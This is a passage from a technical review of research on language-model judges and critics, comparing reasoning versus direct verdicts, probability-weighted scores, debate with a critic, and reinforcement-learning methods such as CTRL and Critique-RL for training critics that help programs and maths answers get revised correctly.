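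Before this training, asking the models to reason first did not help. Llama-3 8B scored 63.4% on the same section when it gave its verdict directly and 58.8% when it reasoned first. Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.3% directly and 77.8% with reasoning. So the pessimistic reading of JETTS looks right for small models of that generation.

Think-J also provides evidence on how long the reasoning should be. Its training starts with 707 example judgments by DeepSeek-R1, each with long working followed by a short explanation. Huang and colleagues shortened these to the explanation alone. After online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from fresh attempts of its own, Llama-3 8B scored 84.1% overall on RewardBench with the shortened examples and 78.7% with the full ones. It scored 80.8% with no examples, so the full ones were worse than none. The gap was smaller (83.2% against 81.4%) with a second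 training method, in which the model learned from a fixed set of good and bad judgments.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that most judgments depend on one key factor, and that naming it is enough. That is plausible for a chatbot's answer that ignores half the request, but less convincing for a program, where most of the work is finding an input that breaks it and the explanation only reports the result. J1's pairwise judges, which were free to write more or less, mostly settled at around 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither result is strong evidence about current reasoning models, which write out much longer reasoning.

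### The same judge with thinking on and off

Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, makes this easier to test because users can turn off the extended working that the model writes before it responds. The model's parameters are the same either way, so differences in training can't explain the result, whereas they could with SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic in JETTS.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three sizes of Qwen3 on RewardBench and showed each pair in both orders. The accuracies are percentages, with thinking off and then on:

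| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |
| Ordinary chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |

The average gain from thinking is about 10 points for the 4B model. The gain is 19 to 21 points in mathematics and code at every model size, but close to zero in safety for the two smaller models. A detailed list of criteria worked better than thinking for safety, where the judge has to apply a policy more than work anything out.

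Thinking also rarely made a right verdict wrong. In mathematics and code, the 4B judge was right with thinking on and wrong with it off for 16.6% of the pairs, while the reverse was true for 1.7%. When the two answers swapped places, the judge chose the same answer 96.4% of the time with thinking on and 76.4% with it off.

Jayarao and colleagues tested whether other uses of extra computation could help the 4B model as much as thinking. With thinking off, taking the majority of three verdicts raised its score in mathematics and code from 77.1% to 77.8%. Adding seven worked examples of judgments to the prompt raised it to 79.2%, at almost nine times the computation. The best alternative was a reference answer by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised it to 85.7%. Thinking raised it to 96.1% for about 2.5 times the computation, so the gain from thinking is hard to attribute to computation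 alone.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench. Gains were again largest in mathematics and code. In safety and factual knowledge they were small, and thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. These are the overall figures:

| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Tokens with thinking on, relative to off |
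|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1× |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3× |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4× |

The two studies' figures for computation seem to conflict because they measure different things. Jayarao and colleagues estimate all the computation, including the reading of the question and both answers, which takes the same amount in either mode. By their estimates, the computation the 4B judge used for writing rose about sevenfold in mathematics and code, close to the sixfold rise in tokens here.

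In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two solutions differed on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the answer is 8. With thinking off, the judge preferred the wrong solution because its explanations were more detailed. With thinking on, it did the calculation, got 8 and chose correctly. But in a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the short response led to the right verdict and the longer reasoning led to the wrong one.

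However, neither study compares reasoning with no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues prompted their judge for a short explanation even with thinking off. Judging by Jayarao and colleagues' estimates, their judge also wrote far more than a bare verdict in that mode. The experiments show that reasoning at length works better than a brief explanation, at least for small models trained to solve problems that way. This fits the JETTS results quite well, since none of the judges there had such training.

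Because reasoning uses many tokens and helps unevenly, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide when to use it. They also tested the program on a pair of Llama-based judges. The ordinary judge was right 67.3% of the time and the reasoning judge 79.9%, with 4.1 times as many tokens. Letting the program choose between them for each case gave 80.4% accuracy with 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary judge. Asking the judge whether it needed to reason was useless, because Qwen3's answer was yes more than 99% of the time.

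### Telling apart two programs by the same model

RewardBench is a fairly easy test because judges can often identify the better answer by its style. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,055 programming-contest problems. In code generation, the judge must pick between two programs, only one of which passes every test. In code repair, it also sees a broken program with its error message and must pick the repair that works. In test generation, it must pick the test case with the correct expected output. The answers come from strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose mistakes are often subtle.

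The benchmark has 5,352 pairs, and Jiang and colleagues ran 26 judges on each pair in both orders. These are some of the results, with chance at 50%:

| Judge | What it does before the verdict | Generation | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Nothing | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Explains | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Explains | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
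| Qwen3 8B | Thinks at length | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| QwQ 32B | Thinks at length | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Thinks at length | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinks at length | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

No judge without extended thinking averaged as much as 60%. Skywork-Critic and Self-Taught Evaluator, the two JETTS judges in the table, scored almost the same, although only one of them writes explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to write its own solution first and compare the candidates with it, but still scored only 59.1%. Qwen3 8B beat all three. The thinking models are also newer and better at programming, so this isn't as clean a test of thinking as the Qwen3 switch. But it does show that the gains extend to pairs where style offers little help.

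Training a thinking model to judge didn't improve its score on this benchmark. RM-R1's developers built the judge from versions of Qwen trained to imitate R1. The 32B version averaged 62.6%, while the model it started from averaged 67.7%. At 14B the figures were 63.1% and 64.7%. AceReason-Nemotron, which Nvidia trained from the same 14B model to solve mathematics and programming problems, reached 73.9% without training in judging.

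Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contain too little code and too much general human preference. That would also fit J1's smaller gains on code. J1 started from models that had not learned to reason at length, so training had more room to improve them. For a model that already reasons well, practice at solving problems may help more than practice at judging chatbot answers, though two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

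Even the thinking judges are still erratic. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the least affected. When judges scored each program separately, about half the pairs tied.

Reranking is harder still, because the judge has to rank a correct program above every wrong one in the sample. Given five programs per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 81.9% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written them, but only 42.5% of the time when it had written them itself.

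### When a second model writes the criticism

A judge can also read reasoning that another model has written. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave weaker judges the answers of stronger models and asked whether each answer was correct. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer without a reply. In the other, which they call debate, a second copy of the stronger model also examined the answer and chose whether to argue that it was right or wrong.

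The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
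|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached a correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its criticism as something to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The improvement came mainly from judges no longer approving wrong answers.

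Their shorter account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a case of each kind. In one, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are direct children of the root, but the program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing input, n = 3 and s = 3, which the program accepts even though no three-node tree has a sum below 5. The judge worked through this input and changed its verdict.

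In the other case, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that failed only for n = 0, and the critic identified exactly that input. The judge drew up a table of checks, but its row for n = 0 relied on a special case that didn't exist in the code. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence, so the critique made no difference to the verdict.

One round of criticism was enough in the successful pairings, where removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Elasky and colleagues also tried two defenders instead of one on the programming problems. This didn't close the gap, so the benefit there probably doesn't come just from giving the judge more text.

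The gains on code are less impressive than they first appear. Only one of the three programming pairs improved, and its gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many right answers when it had no critic. The two gains that look most relevant to current models, with Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 as judges, are both on puzzles. On mathematics and code, the comparisons of thinking on and off include no model larger than 8B parameters.

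It is also unclear how much the critic's reasons add to its verdict, because none of the main conditions shows the judge only the word "agree" or "disagree". In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so anyone willing to trust the critic could have used its verdict directly. The weaker judge is useful when the stronger model can't be trusted, and then it matters a great deal whether the judge checks what it reads.

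## The view that a verdict is better read from the model's probabilities

The LLM judges described so far give their verdicts as text. A third view is that a text verdict omits much of the judge's information about an answer, and that writing an explanation first can make it omit even more.

Before a language model prints a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could print. A judge scoring an answer from 1 to 9 therefore has a probability for each of the nine digits. Printing the most likely digit, the mode of the distribution, discards the other eight probabilities. The alternative is to take the mean, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results.

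Suppose a judge scores two programs for the same task, with these probabilities:

| Program | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 6.3 |

The judge prints 7 for both programs, so anyone using that score for reranking would have to choose between them at random. The mean score under the judge's probabilities is one point higher for program A.

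The same thing happens with a judge that answers only yes or no. It prints "yes" whether the probability of "yes" is 0.55 or 0.95. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the printed word as a one-bit version of the distribution, which creates many ties and discards most of the information needed to rank answers.

### The mean against the most likely score

The main evidence comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences. The judges scored each answer alone, scored both answers in one response, or named the better one. Whenever a judge saw two answers together, the researchers ran both orders and combined the results. They tested each method with and without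 asking for a brief explanation before the verdict. A tie counted as half a correct verdict.

The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Each case is one combination of judge, judging method, prompt and question category. The cases share judges and questions, so they aren't 120 independent tests, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

When the judge scores answers one at a time, ties explain nearly all of the advantage of using the mean of its score distribution over its most likely score. When Llama-3.1-8B gave no explanation, its most likely scores tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs. Each tie counts as half correct, whereas the mean picked the right answer on 69% of those pairs. That difference adds about 6.7 points to overall accuracy, and the actual gap was 7.1 (79.3% against 72.2%). The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 points, and the actual gap was 4.0.

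Asking the judge to print a score on a finer scale doesn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's printed scores tied slightly more often (20% of pairs, up from 17%) and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B tied less often but was no more accurate.

Probabilities also help when swapping the order of the answers changes the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. The printed verdicts cancel out, but the average probability, 65%, still favours A. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge and ties allowed, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

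### How an explanation narrows the distribution

More surprisingly, when the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. With Llama-3.1-8B scoring one answer at a time, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3%.

The gains extend to mathematics and code, where an explanation ought to be most useful. These are the accuracies on that section of RewardBench, using the mean, with an explanation and then without:

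| Judge | Scores one answer | Scores both together | Names the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0 → 88.0 | 91.9 → 92.4 | 93.0 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 → 81.9 | 81.7 → 87.6 | 78.3 → 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.2 → 77.5 | 67.8 → 80.2 | 63.8 → 50.6 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 61.3 → 77.6 | 73.0 → 75.1 | 69.8 → 44.1 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that writing down one line of reasoning commits the judge to it. Suppose a judge can't tell whether a loop skips the last element of a list. Asked for a score at once, it might put 60% on 8 and 40% on 3, for a mean of 6. If it first writes that the loop covers every element, it will put nearly all the probability on 8. The written reasoning removes uncertainty that was useful for ranking this program against others, without establishing whether the loop is correct.

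The measured distributions fit this account. For single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5. Leaving out the explanation also improved results from the mean score by 6.5 points on average across the four judges, against 1.4 for the most likely score, as one would expect if explanations do harm mainly by reducing the spread. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) makes the related point that when a judge writes its reasoning first, the verdict token only copies a decision already made in the text, so its probabilities carry little information about the alternatives.

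A narrower distribution isn't bad in itself, though. If the judge had traced the loop correctly, its greater certainty would have been justified. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite found that the same narrowing helps models solve numerical problems. The harm comes from explanations that commit the judge to a verdict without checking it, much like the JETTS critique that called a wrong count accurate.

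The last column of the table is the exception, because all three small models need the explanation when they have to name the better answer. Without it, Mistral does no better than chance and Prometheus does worse than chance. Wang and colleagues think comparing two answers demands more of a judge than scoring one, so a weak model gains more from the reasoning than it loses in spread. Scoring both answers in one response mostly avoids the problem, perhaps because writing two scores is itself a small intermediate step.

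### Reading a verdict that the judge hasn't reached

The collapse may also have a technical cause. To get a verdict without an explanation, Wang and colleagues started the small models' responses with fixed words such as "Rating A:" and read the probabilities of the next token. This always produces a verdict, even if the model would otherwise have started to work through the problem.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often a forced reading of this kind goes wrong. They told five small judges to answer with a single character and checked whether the most likely first token was a verdict. For three Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, it was something else on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. Qwen3-8B had this problem on about half of the JudgeBench pairs but on none of a set of short instruction-following comparisons, presumably because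 it tends to work through JudgeBench's technical questions step by step.

Over 924 such pairs, the forced verdict changed with the order of the answers 89.7% of the time, almost always favouring whichever came first. When the judges could write before deciding, the verdict changed 47.5% of the time. Accuracy differed little, by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs either way. So forced verdicts are a poor way to measure a judge's bias, but they are usually about as accurate as verdicts given after writing.

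### Judges without their reasoning

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out the explanation does more harm than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

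SAGE measures, without an answer key, how often a judge's verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places, and how many verdicts would have to change to form a consistent ranking. In the main experiment, the judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. In a follow-up, Feng and colleagues told 13 judges to print only the verdict.

On the first measure, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on easy pairs and 7 less consistent on hard pairs. On hard pairs, Qwen3-30B's failure rate rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%. Feng and colleagues conclude that weak judges need the explanation and that some of the strongest can do without it. Their figures support this only loosely, since GPT-4o-mini was one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs, yet its failure rate also fell, from 50% to 42%.

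In mathematics, difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the judge's strength. Without the explanation, 12 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs, but 9 of the 13 became more consistent on hard ones. One possible reason is that six solutions by the same model often share a final answer, and a judge that explains its verdict criticises minor differences between them.

But a judge can be consistent without being correct. One that always picked the longer answer would get a nearly perfect score on SAGE, as would one that called every pair a tie. Feng and colleagues respond that less consistent judges also make more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across the 13 models. That is good evidence for using SAGE to compare models, but it doesn't show that a single model's accuracy rises or falls with its consistency when the prompt changes.

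The follow-up also restricted only the printed response. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally think before they respond, so the instruction may have removed their explanation but not their reasoning. SAGE uses printed verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the mean would have made up for the missing explanation. The two studies agree where they overlap. Llama-3.1-8B got worse without an explanation in SAGE, as it did in Wang and colleagues' study when it had to name the better answer.

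### Averaging over scores, runs and criteria

A more recent system combines reasoning with probabilities. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ask the judge to analyse two attempts at a task and then score each on a 20-point scale. The scale uses letters because a single token can then stand for each level. They take the mean over the 20 levels, repeat the evaluation K times for each of C criteria, and average everything:

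R = (1 / CK) · Σ (over criteria and runs) Σ (over levels) probability of level × value of level

For programming agents, the three criteria are that the attempt meets the specification, the output has the right form, and the logs are free of errors.

Kwok and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks for agents. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with 20. "One score token" presumably means reading only the most likely score, since a one-point scale would give every attempt the same score. Going from one run to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Each of the three criteria alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

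In one example, two attempts to speed up a database query looked almost equally good, but only one had properly checked that the new query returned the same output. Over 100 runs, printed scores from 1 to 5 favoured the right attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The mean score weighted by the model's probabilities was right 69 times and wrong 31 on the same scale, and right 77 times and wrong 23 on the 20-point scale. The probabilities carried information about which attempt was better, but the printed scores never picked the wrong one.

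Ties also make some of the gains look larger than they are. Some commercial models, including GPT-5.5, don't provide their probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read the scores from Gemini's probabilities. With one run, this method was right on 80.1% of pairs, against 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own printed scores. The printed scores tied on 10.9% of pairs, and by the paper's description a tie counts as a miss. Tossing a coin for each tie would raise the printed scores' accuracy to about 80.3%, and they would also be level with or slightly ahead of Gemini's probabilities at 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs. So this experiment gives no evidence that the probabilities are better than printed scores with a coin toss for ties. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving ties half credit.

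The same cause may partly explain the rise from 73.1% to 77.5%. A measure less affected by ties, the average gap between right and wrong attempts divided by the gap's standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799.

None of this supports dropping the reasoning. The prompt tells the judge to analyse both attempts carefully before scoring, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices test a version without that step. The experiment with GPT-5.5 suggests that better reasoning improves the verdict even when the score comes from the probabilities. Gemini's probabilities gave the right verdict on 74.7% of pairs after its own analysis and on 80.1% after it read GPT-5.5's, with no ties in either case.

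Kwok and colleagues also used the method for reranking. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks on average. Using the method to choose among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, and a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0%, while a judge that printed a score for each solution reached 83.3% with half as many evaluations. The method also compares solutions with each other, so its gains can't be attributed to the probabilities alone.

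### Which reasoning, and which way of reading

These results differ most clearly from the thinking on/off studies in the kind of reasoning used. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked models without training in long reasoning for a short explanation, using a prompt that lists creativity and depth alongside accuracy. Qwen3, which gained much from thinking in mathematics and code, had been trained to work through problems at length. A short explanation can commit a judge to a verdict before it has checked anything, whereas long reasoning gives it a chance to find the error. None of these studies compared the score distributions of a model like Qwen3 with thinking on and off, so it is unclear whether long reasoning also removes useful uncertainty from the distribution.

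Probabilities help most when the judge scores answers one at a time, because printed scores often tie, as they did in JETTS and CodeJudgeBench. Taking the mean would be an obvious thing to try there, since scoring answers separately would still take little compute. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this on chat questions. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of pairs on which separate scores conflicted with direct comparisons fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Part of that drop follows from the definition of a conflict, which includes equal scores whenever the direct comparison picks a winner.

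Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging their scores also keeps the reasoning and recovers some of the spread. J1's large gain from averaging 32 scores per program suggests that this works, though it takes 32 times the computation. Reading the probabilities once takes far less, but a probability doesn't show which line of the program the generator should change.

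## The view that critics help generators once trained to do so

A fourth view is that critiques have disappointed because nobody selected them for their effect on the generator. The judges in JETTS learned from text that accompanied good verdicts, and J1's training rewarded the verdict alone. A judge trained in either way could write "handle edge cases" beneath every wrong program and still do well, even though a generator would need a more useful critique to fix the program. The proposed remedy is to show each critique to a generator, let it revise its answer, and reward the critic if the revision is right.

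In mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply this reward, so nobody has to define a good critique or pay people to write examples.

### How CTRL learns from revisions

Xie and colleagues published their critic, CTRL, in February 2025, two months before JETTS. They trained it from the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 18,820 programming problems with tests. The generator is a second copy of the same base model, whose weights stay fixed during training. Each critique consists of an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and they instruct the critic in its prompt not to write out a solution.

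Untrained, the critic seldom writes anything that leads to a fix, so rewarding successful revisions from the start would give it little to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore begin by letting it see the test results, in the form of a hint:

- If the program passes every test, the hint recommends brief praise.
- If it fails every test, the hint recommends starting again.
- If it fails some tests, the hint gives an input with the expected and actual outputs.
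- If it crashes, the hint gives the error message.

For the second-largest function, the hint would be that [5, 5, 3] should give 3 but gives 5. The critic then has to explain the failure without mentioning the hint, and the researchers discard any critique that mentions it. Next they fine-tune the critic to write the remaining critiques from the problem and program alone. They hope it learns to find such failures without seeing test results.

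The hints are valuable while the critic can see them. On CodeContests, critiques written with access to the test results raised the share of programs that passed from 7.88% to 11.76% and broke no program that was already correct. Giving the raw test results to the generator raised the share only to 8.97%.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and the generator produces one revision for each. A critique scores 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. As in J1's training, the algorithm compares each score with the group's average and makes critiques that score above it more likely. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, the scores are equal and the critic learns nothing from that program.

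Comparing critiques with each other in this way avoids predicting how good a critique will be. Xie and colleagues first tried an algorithm that uses a second network to make these predictions, but the predictions were too unstable to be useful.

### Fewer broken programs and more repaired ones

These are the results on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, in percent. The last two columns are again rates converted from the paper's shares of all problems.

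| Critique | Programs that pass | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Self-critique, untrained | 8.36 | 2.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 5.3 | 26 |
| CTRL, fine-tuning only | 8.36 | 3.8 | 38 |
| CTRL, with reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 5.1 | 11 |
| CTRL, two rounds | 14.18 | 7.9 | 12 |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.8 | 11 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 10.0 | 11 |

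Compared with self-critique, the trained critic doubled the rate of repairs and halved the rate of breakages, from 23% to 11%. GPT-4o's critiques repaired about as many programs as CTRL's did in one round, but broke more than twice as many. The breakage rates are based on few programs, because fewer than one in twelve passed at the start, but the drop is what one would hope to see from this reward.

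Later rounds add less than the first. If the one-round rates had held in every round, the revision formula would give a pass rate of 22% after five rounds, but the actual rate was 16.24%. The programs that are still wrong after a round or two are probably harder to fix, and the loop also stops whenever the critic mistakenly approves a program.

Training also led the critic to prompt larger rewrites. Xie and colleagues measured how similar each revised program was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.48 after self-critique and 0.31 after CTRL's critiques. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the original programs, although more of the revised programs passed overall.

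One of CTRL's published critiques suggests how this can happen. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it double-counts any substring that meets both. For the string 10 with k = 1, it returns 6, although there are only three substrings. The critique mentions the overlap, but it also says, wrongly, that the program doesn't consider every substring. It recommends looping over all the substrings and testing each one. That is slower than necessary, but a generator that follows the advice will get the right count.

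### Advice for a stronger generator

CTRL learned to advise a copy of itself. Xie and colleagues also used it to criticise programs by GPT-4o, with these pass rates:

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, one round | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
| GPT-4o, one round | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| CTRL, one round | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |
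| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, five rounds | 19.52 | 35.54 | 76.08 |
| GPT-4o, five rounds | 20.61 | 35.18 | 76.61 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 |

On CodeContests, critiques from CTRL, a weaker model, helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4o's own critiques did, and the gap grew over five rounds. On MBPP+, CTRL's main advantage was that it didn't lower the score, whereas five rounds with either of the other critics did. But on LiveCodeBench, training made the critic worse for GPT-4o, even though CTRL had been the best of the three critics there when Qwen2.5-Coder was the generator. So what CTRL learned carries over to another generator on the hardest problems, but not reliably.

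### Judging well and advising well

CTRL trained its critic in two stages, and only the second raised the share of programs that passed after revision. The first stage, fine-tuning, raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts on CodeContests, measured by macro-F1, from 61.2 to 68.6, but the pass rate stayed at 8.36%. The second, reinforcement learning, added 3.4 points to the pass rate and only half a point to the verdict score.

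A model can become much better at judging answers without giving more useful critiques. The fine-tuned critic's feedback helped the generator repair more programs than the untrained critic's did, but it also led the generator to break 38% of the correct ones. A plausible reason is that the fine-tuned critic had learned to imitate critiques that cited a specific failure. Without the test results, it had to guess what the failure was, and a specific wrong guess can lead the generator to change correct code.

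Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in rewarding only the revision when they trained critics for mathematics in *Critique-RL*. They began with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and tried three rewards. The first, like CTRL's, was 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracted the original answer's score from the revision's. The third gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 for any wrong revision.

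Critics trained with the first two rewards approved answers too readily. They kept the generator from spoiling right answers but hardly helped it fix wrong ones. This is unsurprising when most answers are already right, since approving them is an easy way to earn the reward. The two rewards also had similar effects, as expected, because for any given answer they differ only by a constant. Critics trained with the third reward found fault too readily, which led the generator to fix more wrong answers but also put right ones at risk. With each reward, the critic became better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognizing the other kind.

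Xi and colleagues address this by training the critic's verdicts first. In stage one, the critic earns a reward only for correctly labelling the original answer. In stage two, it earns rewards for both a right verdict and a right revision, with a penalty for drifting too far from the stage-one model. The results below use Qwen2.5-7B as both critic and generator. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

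| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Accuracy of verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| CTRL's method | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

Xi and colleagues also removed each stage in turn, using the 3B model on MATH. Before either stage, the fine-tuned critic's verdicts were 66.5% accurate, and the generator reached 44.2% accuracy with its help. Stage one raised verdict accuracy by 12 points, to 78.7%, but the generator's accuracy by less than 2, to 45.9%. Stage two raised the generator's accuracy to 48.6%. As with CTRL, most of the improvement in the critic's advice came from rewarding revisions. Skipping stage one and using both rewards from the start gave 47.6%, so on this dataset the order of training matters less than including both rewards.

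Critique-RL outperformed the other critics even when Xi and colleagues used an answer key to decide which answers needed revision, so that the critic only had to give advice. Its lead therefore can't be due to better verdicts alone.

The results with other generators are less impressive. Advice from the 7B critic raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from 79.1% to 80.3%, or by about six problems. When the generator was a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, rose from 21.6% to 30.4%. But a critic that had only been fine-tuned raised it to 29.8%, even though just 24% of its verdicts were right, compared with 51% of Critique-RL's. The accuracy of the verdicts therefore can't have been the main reason that generator improved.

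The larger gains are also partly due to the generator's earlier training. Xi and colleagues had trained it on 12,000 examples of revising in response to a critique, so it was unusually good at using critiques. Methods that train the generator without a critic scored lower on MATH. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 7B generator gave 49.8%, and SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself, gave 56.5%. Critique-RL gave 58.4%, a small improvement over SCoRe for a system that needs a second model.

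### Critiques that people like

A more direct approach would be to collect pairs of critiques, ask a capable judge which is better, and train the critic to write the preferred kind. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with its own method, RCO, which is based on revisions.

In RCO, the generator writes five revisions for each critique. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original answer in both orders. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original, and the critique's utility is the average:

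utility = (1/5) · Σ (over the five revisions) score of the revision against the original

If the judge prefers three of the revisions, calls one a tie and rejects one, the utility is 3.5/5 = 0.7. Training then raises the probability of critiques with high utility. The method needs only a preference between two answers, so it also works for dialogue and summaries, which have no answer key.

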